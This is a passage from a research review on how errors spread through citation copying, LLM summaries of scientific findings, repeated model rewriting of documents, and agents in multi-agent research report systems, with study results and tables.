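where *D* is the number of distinct misprints and *T* is the total. For this paper *R* is 45/196, or 23%. The average over the twelve papers was 27%, and a fuller model put it nearer 20%. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that authors copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. The estimate moves a little under scrutiny. When they removed repeats by papers that shared an author, for instance, 23% became 29%. It also comes from famous papers, because others do not attract enough misprints to count.

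Copying a reference doesn't prove that the copier hadn't read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury call copiers "non-readers", and their first report, *Read before you cite!*, put the share of citers who read the original at only about 20%, but in both papers they concede that somebody could copy a reference and still read the work. Chen and colleagues correctly repeat the 70–90% figure as an estimate of copying. In *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper on automated citation checking, it becomes the share of citations that authors copy "without reading the original".

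Authors still seem to copy references from each other's papers. *GhostCite* (2026) reports one reference with the same wrong title in 16 papers at leading AI conferences. Their authors may have copied it from each other, although a shared database or language model could have supplied the same error. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether references that mix up the details of real papers spread by copying after publication.

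The same reasoning works for errors of meaning if the error is odd enough. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study of seven papers that quoted a passage from the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset and also cited the sociologists Cole and Cole, who had introduced three distortions into the passage. Six of the seven papers repeated all three distortions, which would be very hard to do without copying.

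A missing qualifier is much weaker evidence of copying than an added detail, because writers can easily drop a qualifier independently. The 491 articles that left out the hospital setting may have copied one another, or their writers may each have relied on the letter's title. The review *The opioid epidemic*, however, states that the four patients had well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital". Porter and Jick wrote nothing about what happened after discharge, so somebody added this, and it makes the letter look like far better evidence about drugs taken at home. If the phrase turns up in later papers, it probably came from this review or from the review's own source.

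Copying and alteration can also happen together. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced the claim that lichens dominate 8% of the Earth's land surface through 76 academic papers. Larson himself had published the figure as "roughly 8%" in 1987, after hearing it from the lichen expert Vernon Ahmadjian at a 1974 seminar. Neither man offered evidence. In 1995 Ahmadjian published the figure and credited Larson, apparently without realising that Larson had got it from him. Later authors cited one or the other. At least 12 of the 76 papers dropped the "roughly", 17 changed the number to something between 6% and 10%, and at least 18 replaced "dominated" with another term, such as "cover" or "diversity".

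Anyone who opened Larson's 1987 article would see these alterations at once. They would also find the 8% figure there, as cited, and could mark it correct. They would discover that nobody had measured it only by following the references until they ran out.

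## What language models do to the findings they summarise

Over several decades, writers repeating the lichen figure dropped the word "roughly" and replaced the word "dominated". A language model can make similar changes in a single summary. Researchers can count these changes more easily, because they can give a model one abstract and compare its summary with the original.

This comparison finds only the errors the model introduces. A model can also inherit errors, as in the nap report, for example when an abstract already overstates what the study found.

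### Claims that get broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and LLaMA. The original texts were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles, and 600 of the summaries were of the full articles.

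Coders looked for three features in how each text stated its results. A *generic* is a claim about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "many" to limit it, for example "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense claim presents a result as true now and in general, whereas the past tense ties it to the people studied. An action-guiding claim recommends doing something. A conclusion with any of these features counted as generalised, and a summary overgeneralised if its conclusion was generalised and the original's was not.

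One abstract reported that a procedure on the leg veins of patients who were at risk of losing a limb and had no other surgical options "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary stated that the procedure "is a safe and effective treatment option". The summary changed the past tense to the present and "performed successfully" to "effective".

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did, first after a plain request for a summary and then after one with an added instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

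| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

In the study's headline result, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. That range comes from subtracting the original 20 from the lowest and highest counts for the three models. Matching each summary to its own abstract gives a similar range, 29% to 73%. Few summaries changed in the other direction.

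Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model that got the instruction except Claude. Overall, it nearly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant and so think of it more, but they did not test this. They also tried only one wording of the instruction, and it didn't mention tense or scope, which the coders were scoring.

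Experts had already summarised the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, so the models could be compared with people. The experts' summaries were about as general as the articles. In the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high as in the experts' (interval 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio can make a difference in frequency seem larger than it is. If 40% of the experts' summaries had generalised conclusions, a ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many.

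News coverage of this result repeated one error from the paper and added another. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The paper's abstract also uses "likely" loosely to describe an odds ratio. The new error is in the scope of the comparison with experts, which covered only the 600 article summaries, none of them written by Llama.

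Claude's summaries stayed closest to the originals overall, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend it for summarising science. The case is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest version they tested. Its summaries contained 20 more generalised conclusions than the 100 abstracts did, almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 21. They report ChatGPT-4.5's excess as significant and Claude's as not, but the p-values were close, at 0.047 and 0.064.

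All these counts measure summaries against the original text, so they leave out broad claims that were already there. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 original abstracts had generalised conclusions. Nobody judged whether the evidence justified those conclusions. If it didn't, even an accurate summary would have repeated the unjustified claims.

### Spin that passes through

In medicine, *spin* is wording that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found it in 47–71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. Authors may play up a minor outcome that improved, claim a cause without evidence, or extend a result to patients they did not study. Often they just describe the results in optimistic words. *Reporting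 of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found that reports of 20 out of 71 trials used optimistic language for unfavourable results, frequently calling a non-significant finding "encouraging" or a "trend toward improvement".

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the treatment had not significantly improved any main outcome. An earlier team had rewritten each abstract without spin, kept the length within 25 words of the original and replaced the drugs' names with labels like "treatment A". In one pair, the original concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparison drug, while the rewritten version concludes that it was "not more effective".

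The researchers first asked 22 models whether each of the 60 abstracts contained spin. Their average accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97%, while some weak models gave the same answer every time.

The models then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Their ratings were on average 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin. The gap was 0.71 for the clinicians and researchers who had answered the same question in the earlier team's experiment. Every model had a wider gap than the experts, including the models that were good at detecting spin. Some of the gap may be reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes include extra evidence. In the example above, the rewriters added death rates and another outcome that showed no difference. But the experts read the same texts, so the extra evidence doesn't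 explain why the models' ratings moved nearly five times as far.

All 22 models also rewrote the abstracts in plain language at an American fifth-grade reading level. Three of the better spin detectors then rated the treatments from these summaries alone and gave scores 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract had contained spin. The spin evidently survived the simplification, even without any background that a model might add. It is unclear how much of it a patient would notice, because no people rated the summaries, and the size of the gap depended more on which model did the rating than on which wrote the summary. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models had made the spin worse, so their result is evidence that models pass on spin, but not that they create it.

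Three remedies narrowed the gap in benefit ratings, which was 3.38 without them. Giving each model its own earlier verdict on whether the abstract contained spin cut the gap to 2.59, and giving it the correct verdict cut it to 1.94. Asking the model to look for spin and then rate the treatment, in one prompt, worked best and cut the gap to 1.14, which was still wider than the experts'.

The results were weaker on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. The correct verdict reduced the gap from 1.99 to 1.05, but a model's own verdict made no difference. Somebody who wants a summary of an unfamiliar trial doesn't have the correct verdict. The team tested the remedies only on ratings, so it is unclear whether they would remove spin from a written summary.

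A summary can be overconfident because the abstract it relies on is, even when nobody would accuse that abstract of spin. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an open OpenAI model to score how strongly about 14,000 articles stated their main result in different sections. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors usually weigh their results. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections were similar. The scores come from one model and the journals from one publisher, but the pattern matters because a model often has only the abstract to work from when an article is behind a paywall. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" have fallen from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts since language models came into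 use. If models helped write those abstracts, they may have removed qualifiers before anyone asked for a summary.

### Whether newer models do better

The models in both 2025 studies are now old. Tests of 2026 models measure slightly different things, but most show the same tendency.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured changes in how certain claims sound when language models rewrite scientific findings as news or paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. Another model judged which version sounded more certain. It matched the consensus of human raters better than a typical rater did, though the raters agreed only weakly with each other. For three of the larger models, the table gives the percentage of rewrites that raised or lowered the certainty.

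| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology: raised | Radiology: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.4 produced news versions that were more often too cautious than too confident. Journalists changed the certainty of similar findings in 23.9% of cases, counting both increases and decreases, which is less often than any of these models did. The comparison is loose because the journalists may have known more than the one sentence the models were given.

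Smaller models also rewrote 500 whole abstracts. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. These results are the closest to ordinary summarising, although people have not yet checked the judge's work on whole documents. The results also cover only a single rewrite, and repeated rewriting can distort the claims further.

Two pieces of advice from 2025 look doubtful in light of this work. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output least random, because it cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that it increased distortion by 9% to 20%. Instructions also did not backfire this time. When the researchers told models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the original certainty, the share of distorted news rewrites fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The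 instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, which they had not been before.

Systems differ more when they write reports that draw on many sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, scored the main conclusions of such reports against the documents they cited. They counted a conclusion as materially "smoothed" if it was clearly stronger or broader than those documents justified. About a quarter of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were materially smoothed, as were roughly half from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research. Between 1% and 3% of Sol's conclusions were severely smoothed, compared with 22–35% of Gemini's. The method is strict, because in one step a model searches the sources for anything that qualifies or contradicts the claim.

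Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked people to rate summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The raters found human-written summaries more faithful and more informative than those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. They found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent than the human ones, so readers can't rely on clumsy writing to spot an unfaithful summary.

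The recent evidence on spin is thinner. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes a study of more than 500 unpublished preprints in which changing only the presentation raised AI reviewers' scores. That suggests favourable wording still sways models, though the study concerns reviews of papers, not summaries of trials.

### Which omissions change a claim

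Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, responds to Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study by arguing that what counts as a mistake depends on what you think summaries are for. Some of the study's examples support him. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a type of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense extends the finding beyond the trial's participants, which is reasonable because hardly anybody runs a trial just to learn about the people in it. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are often justified and useful, and they didn't check which of the models' broad claims were.

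Even so, the change of tense affects readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 findings in different wordings to 432 people and two models. Generic versions seemed to apply more widely than past-tense ones, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Laypeople also read the generic versions more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so a phrase that an expert takes as shorthand can mislead the public. Asked which wording would best report a typical finding, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, which may help explain why such phrases turn up in its summaries. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the people.

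One way to judge an omission is to ask whether it would lead a reader to expect something that the study gives no reason to expect. One trial in the 2025 study found that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. Leaving out the doses does little harm, since a doctor would look them up anyway. Leaving out the 26 weeks matters more, because these patients may need treatment for decades. Without mention of the placebo, a reader might think the drug had worked better than other drugs, and a patient hoping to lose weight would want to know that it had no effect on body mass index.

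In reports of clinical trials, the most damaging omission is probably the main outcome. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 only the conclusions of 250 cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its main goal. The model classed ten failed trials as successes, though it classified them correctly when given the whole abstract. Six of those ten conclusions did not mention the main outcome, one reported an improvement found only in a subgroup, and one did not make clear which result was the main one. In a comparison set of ten failed trials that the model had recognised from their conclusions, only one conclusion left out the main result for the patients as a whole.

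In the other two of the ten, the better treatment was clearly named. It was the comparison treatment, but the model seems to have mistaken it for the one being tested. A cancer specialist would probably have been able to tell them apart.

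## What happens when models rewrite text many times

A language model can edit a working document dozens of times, with each new version becoming the input for the next edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this process on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average.

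### Edits that a later edit undoes

Long series of edits are hard to test because somebody has to know what the correct document looks like at every stage. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by using reversible edits. In one example, a model splits a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. The same model, with no record of the first session, then merges the files back into one list in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original document, so the researchers can score the result against it without needing a correct answer for the step in between.

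The main experiment chained ten of these round trips, each starting from the output of the previous one. It began with real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. The model also received several related files it did not need, as it often would at work.

For each field, a program breaks both documents into parts and compares them. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips make up 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but writing 800 g lowers it a lot.

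A model could score 100% by returning the document unchanged. As a check for this, GPT-5.4 classified 12,409 edits and rated 93.8% of them as at least partly carried out. About one edit in six was only partial. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

The table gives the average score, in percent, after one, five and ten round trips.

| Model | 1 | 5 | 10 |
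|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| o3 | 85.2 | 58.1 | 48.2 |
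| o1 | 86.4 | 57.6 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.3 | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.1 | 25.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

Short tests can hide differences that appear after many rewrites. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. The irrelevant files lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip but by 6.3 points after ten. In a separate test of document length, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% for documents of about 10,000.

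In most runs, scores fall suddenly, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Laban and colleagues counted a drop of ten points or more in one round trip as a critical failure, and these failures accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's loss. By the end, 55% of its runs had had at least one. Finding no errors in the first few edits is therefore little evidence that the next ones will be accurate.

Models did best on Python code, which 17 of the 19 preserved almost perfectly. They did worse on ordinary prose, which makes up most secondary accounts, than on repetitive, structured files. But the models are improving quickly. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so models released since then probably lose less.

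The experiment leaves out summarising because nobody can undo a summary. Its results apply most directly to a draft report that a model keeps reorganising and reformatting.

### Deleted text and altered text

Rewriting can damage a document by deleting content or by altering it. Laban and colleagues could measure these separately in 38 of the 52 fields by counting the parts that remained. For example, if a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with eight and scores 70%, they attribute 20 points of the loss to deletion and the other 10 to alteration. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

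The experiments did not test why GPT-4o's losses came mostly from deletion and Opus's mostly from alteration. Some of the difference is arithmetic, since a model can't alter text it has already dropped. GPT-4o lost 85 points over ten round trips and Opus lost 27. If the shares of deletion and alteration hold for the whole benchmark, GPT-4o deleted about 60 points' worth of content and altered about 25, while Opus deleted about 7 and altered about 20. Of the content each model kept, GPT-4o got well over half wrong and Opus about a fifth. Opus did better on both deletion and accuracy, but its advantage was much larger on deletion, so most of its loss was alteration. A likely reason is that writing out a whole document without skipping anything is easier than getting every detail right.

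These figures may overstate the contrast, because if a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the number of ingredients stays the same and the loss is recorded as an alteration. When the researchers instead labelled failures one by one, deletions made up 43% of GPT-4o's failures and 28% of Opus's.

Altered text is harder to notice than missing text because the document keeps its length and shape. Readers can see that a recipe skips from step 4 to step 7, but they need the original or some knowledge of baking to see that 800 g of butter is wrong.

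Laban and colleagues tested automatic checkers that could see both versions, but they did not test human readers. GPT-5.4 rated how similar the restored document was to the original. The rank correlation between its ratings and the field-specific scores was 0.63 overall (1 would be perfect agreement). It fell to 0.47 for documents within 20% of the original's length, where a large difference in length could not reveal the damage. Such checkers tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the text still looked much like the original.

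### Earlier chains of translation and rephrasing

An earlier study, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), used weaker models, longer chains and shorter texts. Small open models translated passages of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back, 100 times. One news item originally reported that a lorry driver had been fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined in dollars because of a large rock. In the version after 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock, and there was an explosion.

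To score each version, the team split it into single facts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. When news articles were translated through Thai, accuracy fell 4.5 times as steeply as through French with one model, and 5.4 times with the other. The team attributes this to the distance between the languages and to how much of the models' training text was in each. Lower temperature and stricter prompts reduced the loss of accuracy. Lower temperature may not help preserve qualifiers, however, since Belem and colleagues found the opposite effect for those.

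Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, asked where such chains end up. They started from 20 human texts and had models rephrase them, continue them or take inspiration from them, 50 times in a row. They measured the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of each version, and for each property fitted a line

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is close to 0, the chain ends at nearly the same value wherever it starts. A text that starts at *I*/(1 − *s*) would also end there, and Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor. Suppose the property is difficulty, measured in years of schooling. If *I* = 8 and *s* = 0.2, the attractor is 10 years. A text that starts at 20 ends at 12, and one that starts at 5 ends at 9.

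Chains of rewrites drifted towards typical values. The pull was stronger under loose instructions than under strict ones, and stronger for toxicity than for length. The more recent *Lost Before Translation*, a set of five studies from 2026, similarly reports heavy loss at the start of a chain and then stability, with texts converging on moderate defaults. Emotional intensity faded, and a text's structure survived better than its signals of how certain the claims were.

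### Fitting the compounding formula

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the average document after one round trip. If it lost 5.7% of the remaining content on every trip, 55.6% (0.943^10) would be left after ten, but the measured score was 71.5%. This comparison treats the score as the share of content still intact, which is only roughly what it measures, but the gap is too large for that approximation to explain.

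Laban and colleagues also ran a longer test of 50 round trips, which supplies the last row of this table.

| Round trips | Measured (%) | Constant loss (%) | Two kinds of content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 79.4 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| 10 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| 50 | 58.7 | 5.3 | 66.6 |

The formula is close for the first three round trips, then predicts far too much damage. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip but only 0.8% of the remaining content in the tenth.

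The last column shows a mixture like the earlier example with claims, in which two-thirds of the content is safe and the other third loses about 17% in every round trip. This curve stays within one point of all ten scores from the main experiment, but that is weak evidence for the mixture because its two adjustable numbers were chosen to match the data. In the long run the curve levels off at 67%, while the measured score kept falling, so the content treated as safe must also wear away, but much more slowly.

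The critical failures fit the explanation that most of the fragile documents fail early. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had a critical failure. Of the runs that completed nine round trips without one, only about 4% had their first in the tenth.

Repeating the same edits probably slows the loss. In the main experiment by Laban and colleagues, most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips often repeated earlier ones. In a side experiment, GPT-5.4 ended at 87.1% when it did and undid the same edit ten times, and at 66.9% when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues suspect that ten different edits per document would have done more damage than their main experiment shows. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found that repeated rephrasing or translation sometimes settles into a small set of recurring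 sentences. Further rounds then cause no new loss.

Changes in certainty slow down too. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, Belem and colleagues found that it had raised the stated certainty of 20% of them after one pass and 40% after five. If each pass had changed 20% of the remaining sentences, the total after five would have been 67%. With sentences from scientific papers, most of the change came in the first pass. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, which may be why the models kept removing them for longer.

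The formula comes closest to the measured result in an experiment from *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026). A model received a brief containing twelve facts and had to pass them all on to another copy of itself, which did the same, for six handovers. When a small model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote prose under an instruction to keep every fact, 96.2% of the facts remained after the first handover and 81.7% after the sixth, compared with the formula's prediction of 79.3%. When the same model had to write the facts as JSON, a format with labelled fields, 80.0% remained after the first handover and about 75% after the sixth, compared with a prediction of 26%. Most of the JSON losses came from converting the brief into fields, and few facts were lost when the fields were copied afterwards.

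Zeng also tested a much stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, which kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six handovers in every format. This does not contradict the results on editing, because passing facts on is easier than reorganising a document. But it means that a model's error rate on one task is a poor guide to its error rate on another.

### Letting a step see the original

In all of these chains, each step after the first receives only the previous step's output. A model in the middle of a chain therefore can't check a doubtful figure the way a person can, by opening the source.

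Zeng tested what happens to an error by replacing one person's name with a wrong one after the third handover between copies of the small model. The wrong name was still there after the sixth handover in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format. The right name survived about as often in unaltered chains. Nothing else in the brief indicated whose name belonged there, so even a perfect reader could not have corrected the error.

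*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) compared repeated summarising with keeping the original text. A 1.5-billion-parameter model read a long document in pieces and then had to recall twelve facts from it. When it repeatedly replaced its notes with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and it did worst when it summarised most often. When it kept every piece in an archive and looked up the relevant one to answer each question, it recalled about 95%. The model was small and the facts were easy to look up, so the gap may be smaller in other settings.

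*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4 read correct solutions to puzzles and wrote notes on how to solve them. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The test used 19 puzzles that the model could already solve every time without notes. The model still solved all of them when it wrote its notes from all 19 solutions at once, but when it updated the notes after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% of them by the tenth round.

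They then restricted what the model could do when it updated its notes, and tested it after 400 updates.

| How the model kept its notes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old notes freely | 43.2 |
| Added new notes and could see the old ones | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted notes but did not edit them | 64.0 |
| Added new notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Kept the original solved puzzles, with no notes | 76.6 |

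The last two rows show that summarising each puzzle once lowered the score by 6.6 points. The other 26.8 points, or four-fifths of the total loss, came from building on earlier notes. The table gives at least as much reason to blame the old notes themselves as to blame rewriting in place, which Zhang and colleagues single out as the most damaging step. Among the versions that only added notes, hiding the old ones raised the score by 20 points, while the ban on rewriting alone raised it by 6.8.

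In another version, the model could choose whether to keep the original examples, delete them or turn them into notes. It kept most of them, wrote few notes, and scored about twice as high as when it had to summarise every time. Without the originals, it did no better with its notes than with no notes.

These experiments show that keeping the source helps, though neither has a model correct a draft partway through the chain with the original available. A system that consults the source only when something seems wrong would probably miss many of the errors that the stronger models make, because the altered text gives it little reason to check.

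## Where errors enter a multi-agent research report

Readers can rarely tell from a finished deep research report which of the models involved introduced an error. To find out, Hirsch and colleagues traced faulty sentences back through the three open-source systems that ranked highest in May 2026 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research questions for comparing such tools.

### How text reaches the final report

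An *agent* in these systems is a model with its own instructions and inputs. A *searcher* turns the pages a search engine finds into extracts and summaries. A *researcher* reads those and writes notes with citations. An *orchestrator* assigns the work, reads the notes and assembles the report.

NVIDIA's AI-Q also has a planner that runs its own searches and drafts an outline. According to *Deep Researcher Agent*, part of the system's documentation, the orchestrator sends out researchers twice by default, and after each round it updates its draft and looks for gaps. Besides the notes and the outline, the orchestrator can retrieve a list of the titles and addresses of the pages found, so it can cite a page when it has seen only the title.

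In MS-Agent, a *reporter* writes the draft one chapter at a time and the orchestrator then edits it. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator replaces the whole draft each time it revises.

AI-Q's planner and orchestrator run on GPT-5.2, but its researcher runs on Nemotron Nano, a much smaller model. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano to search, GPT-5 mini to write notes and drafts, and GPT-5 as orchestrator. TrajectoryKit uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for everything. So in AI-Q and MS-Agent, weaker models do most of the reading, and the strongest model receives mainly what they wrote.

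### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Comparing a report with its cited pages can show that a sentence is wrong, but not where the error began. Hirsch and colleagues therefore judge each agent only against the text it received. If a researcher's note wrongly claims that naps prevent accidents and the orchestrator repeats the claim with the note's citation, the orchestrator passes because the error arose earlier.

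A language model, GPT-5 mini, judges one sentence at a time. It skips sentences that need no citation and runs the following checks on each of the others, stopping if the sentence fails one.

1. The judge collects the passages in the agent's inputs that support the sentence. If they do not support all of it, the error is a *hallucination*. AI-Q's orchestrator cited a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for food hygiene and protection against tampering, and drew conclusions about spending on food. Two parts of the sentence had no support in the orchestrator's inputs. The cited page did discuss some of the missing points, so the model may have remembered them from its training.
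2. The judge sets aside any supporting passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*. In a report on machine learning for investors, the orchestrator explained how to see which data a model had attended to. It cited a journal article, but the explanation came from a researcher's remark that had no citation.
3. If the supporting passages have citations and the sentence has none, the error is an *uncited output*. A researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings regardless of price. The orchestrator paraphrased the note and dropped the citation.
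4. If the sentence has citations, the judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If those passages do not support it, the error is *insufficient citations*. A researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited PwC's press release. The release gives the $1 billion. The percentage came from a LinkedIn post and another article, which the researcher did not cite.

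The medical auditors would call the PwC sentence a quotation error because its source does not contain the percentage. They would probably not count the Berkshire sentence because it attributes nothing to a source.

Hirsch and colleagues trace errors through a whole system by first finding the sentences in the final report that need a citation but are not supported by the pages they cite. They check each sentence against the inputs of the agent that wrote it. If the inputs don't support the sentence, they attribute the error to that agent and stop. Otherwise, they repeat the check on the supporting passage and the agent that wrote it, until they find an error or reach an original web page.

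How much to trust the results depends on how accurate the judge is. Two graduate students labelled each of 50 AI-Q sentences by the same rules, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.71, close to the average in the medical audits. The judge's labels matched the settled ones for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. With only 50 sentences, the true match rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 86%.

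Nobody made the same comparison for MS-Agent or TrajectoryKit. The judge, GPT-5 mini, also writes MS-Agent's notes and drafts, so it may miss some of its own errors. Tracing also requires the judge to find the right supporting passages, and it chose the same ones as the students for 75% of the sentences. When the judge has to trace an error back through three agents, it can make a mistake at several points.

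### How often each agent makes mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 English questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each run, which gave 110 to 200 items per row of the table. A mistake is any of the four errors, except in the rows for extracts, where it is an extract that the full page does not support. The planner's row ignores missing citations because AI-Q's plans contain no citations by design.

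| System | Agent | Model | Mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts from one page | Tavily search service | 3.8 |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0 |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0 |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano | 70.8 |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9 |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, extracts from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4 |
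| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9 |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6 |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6 |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8 |
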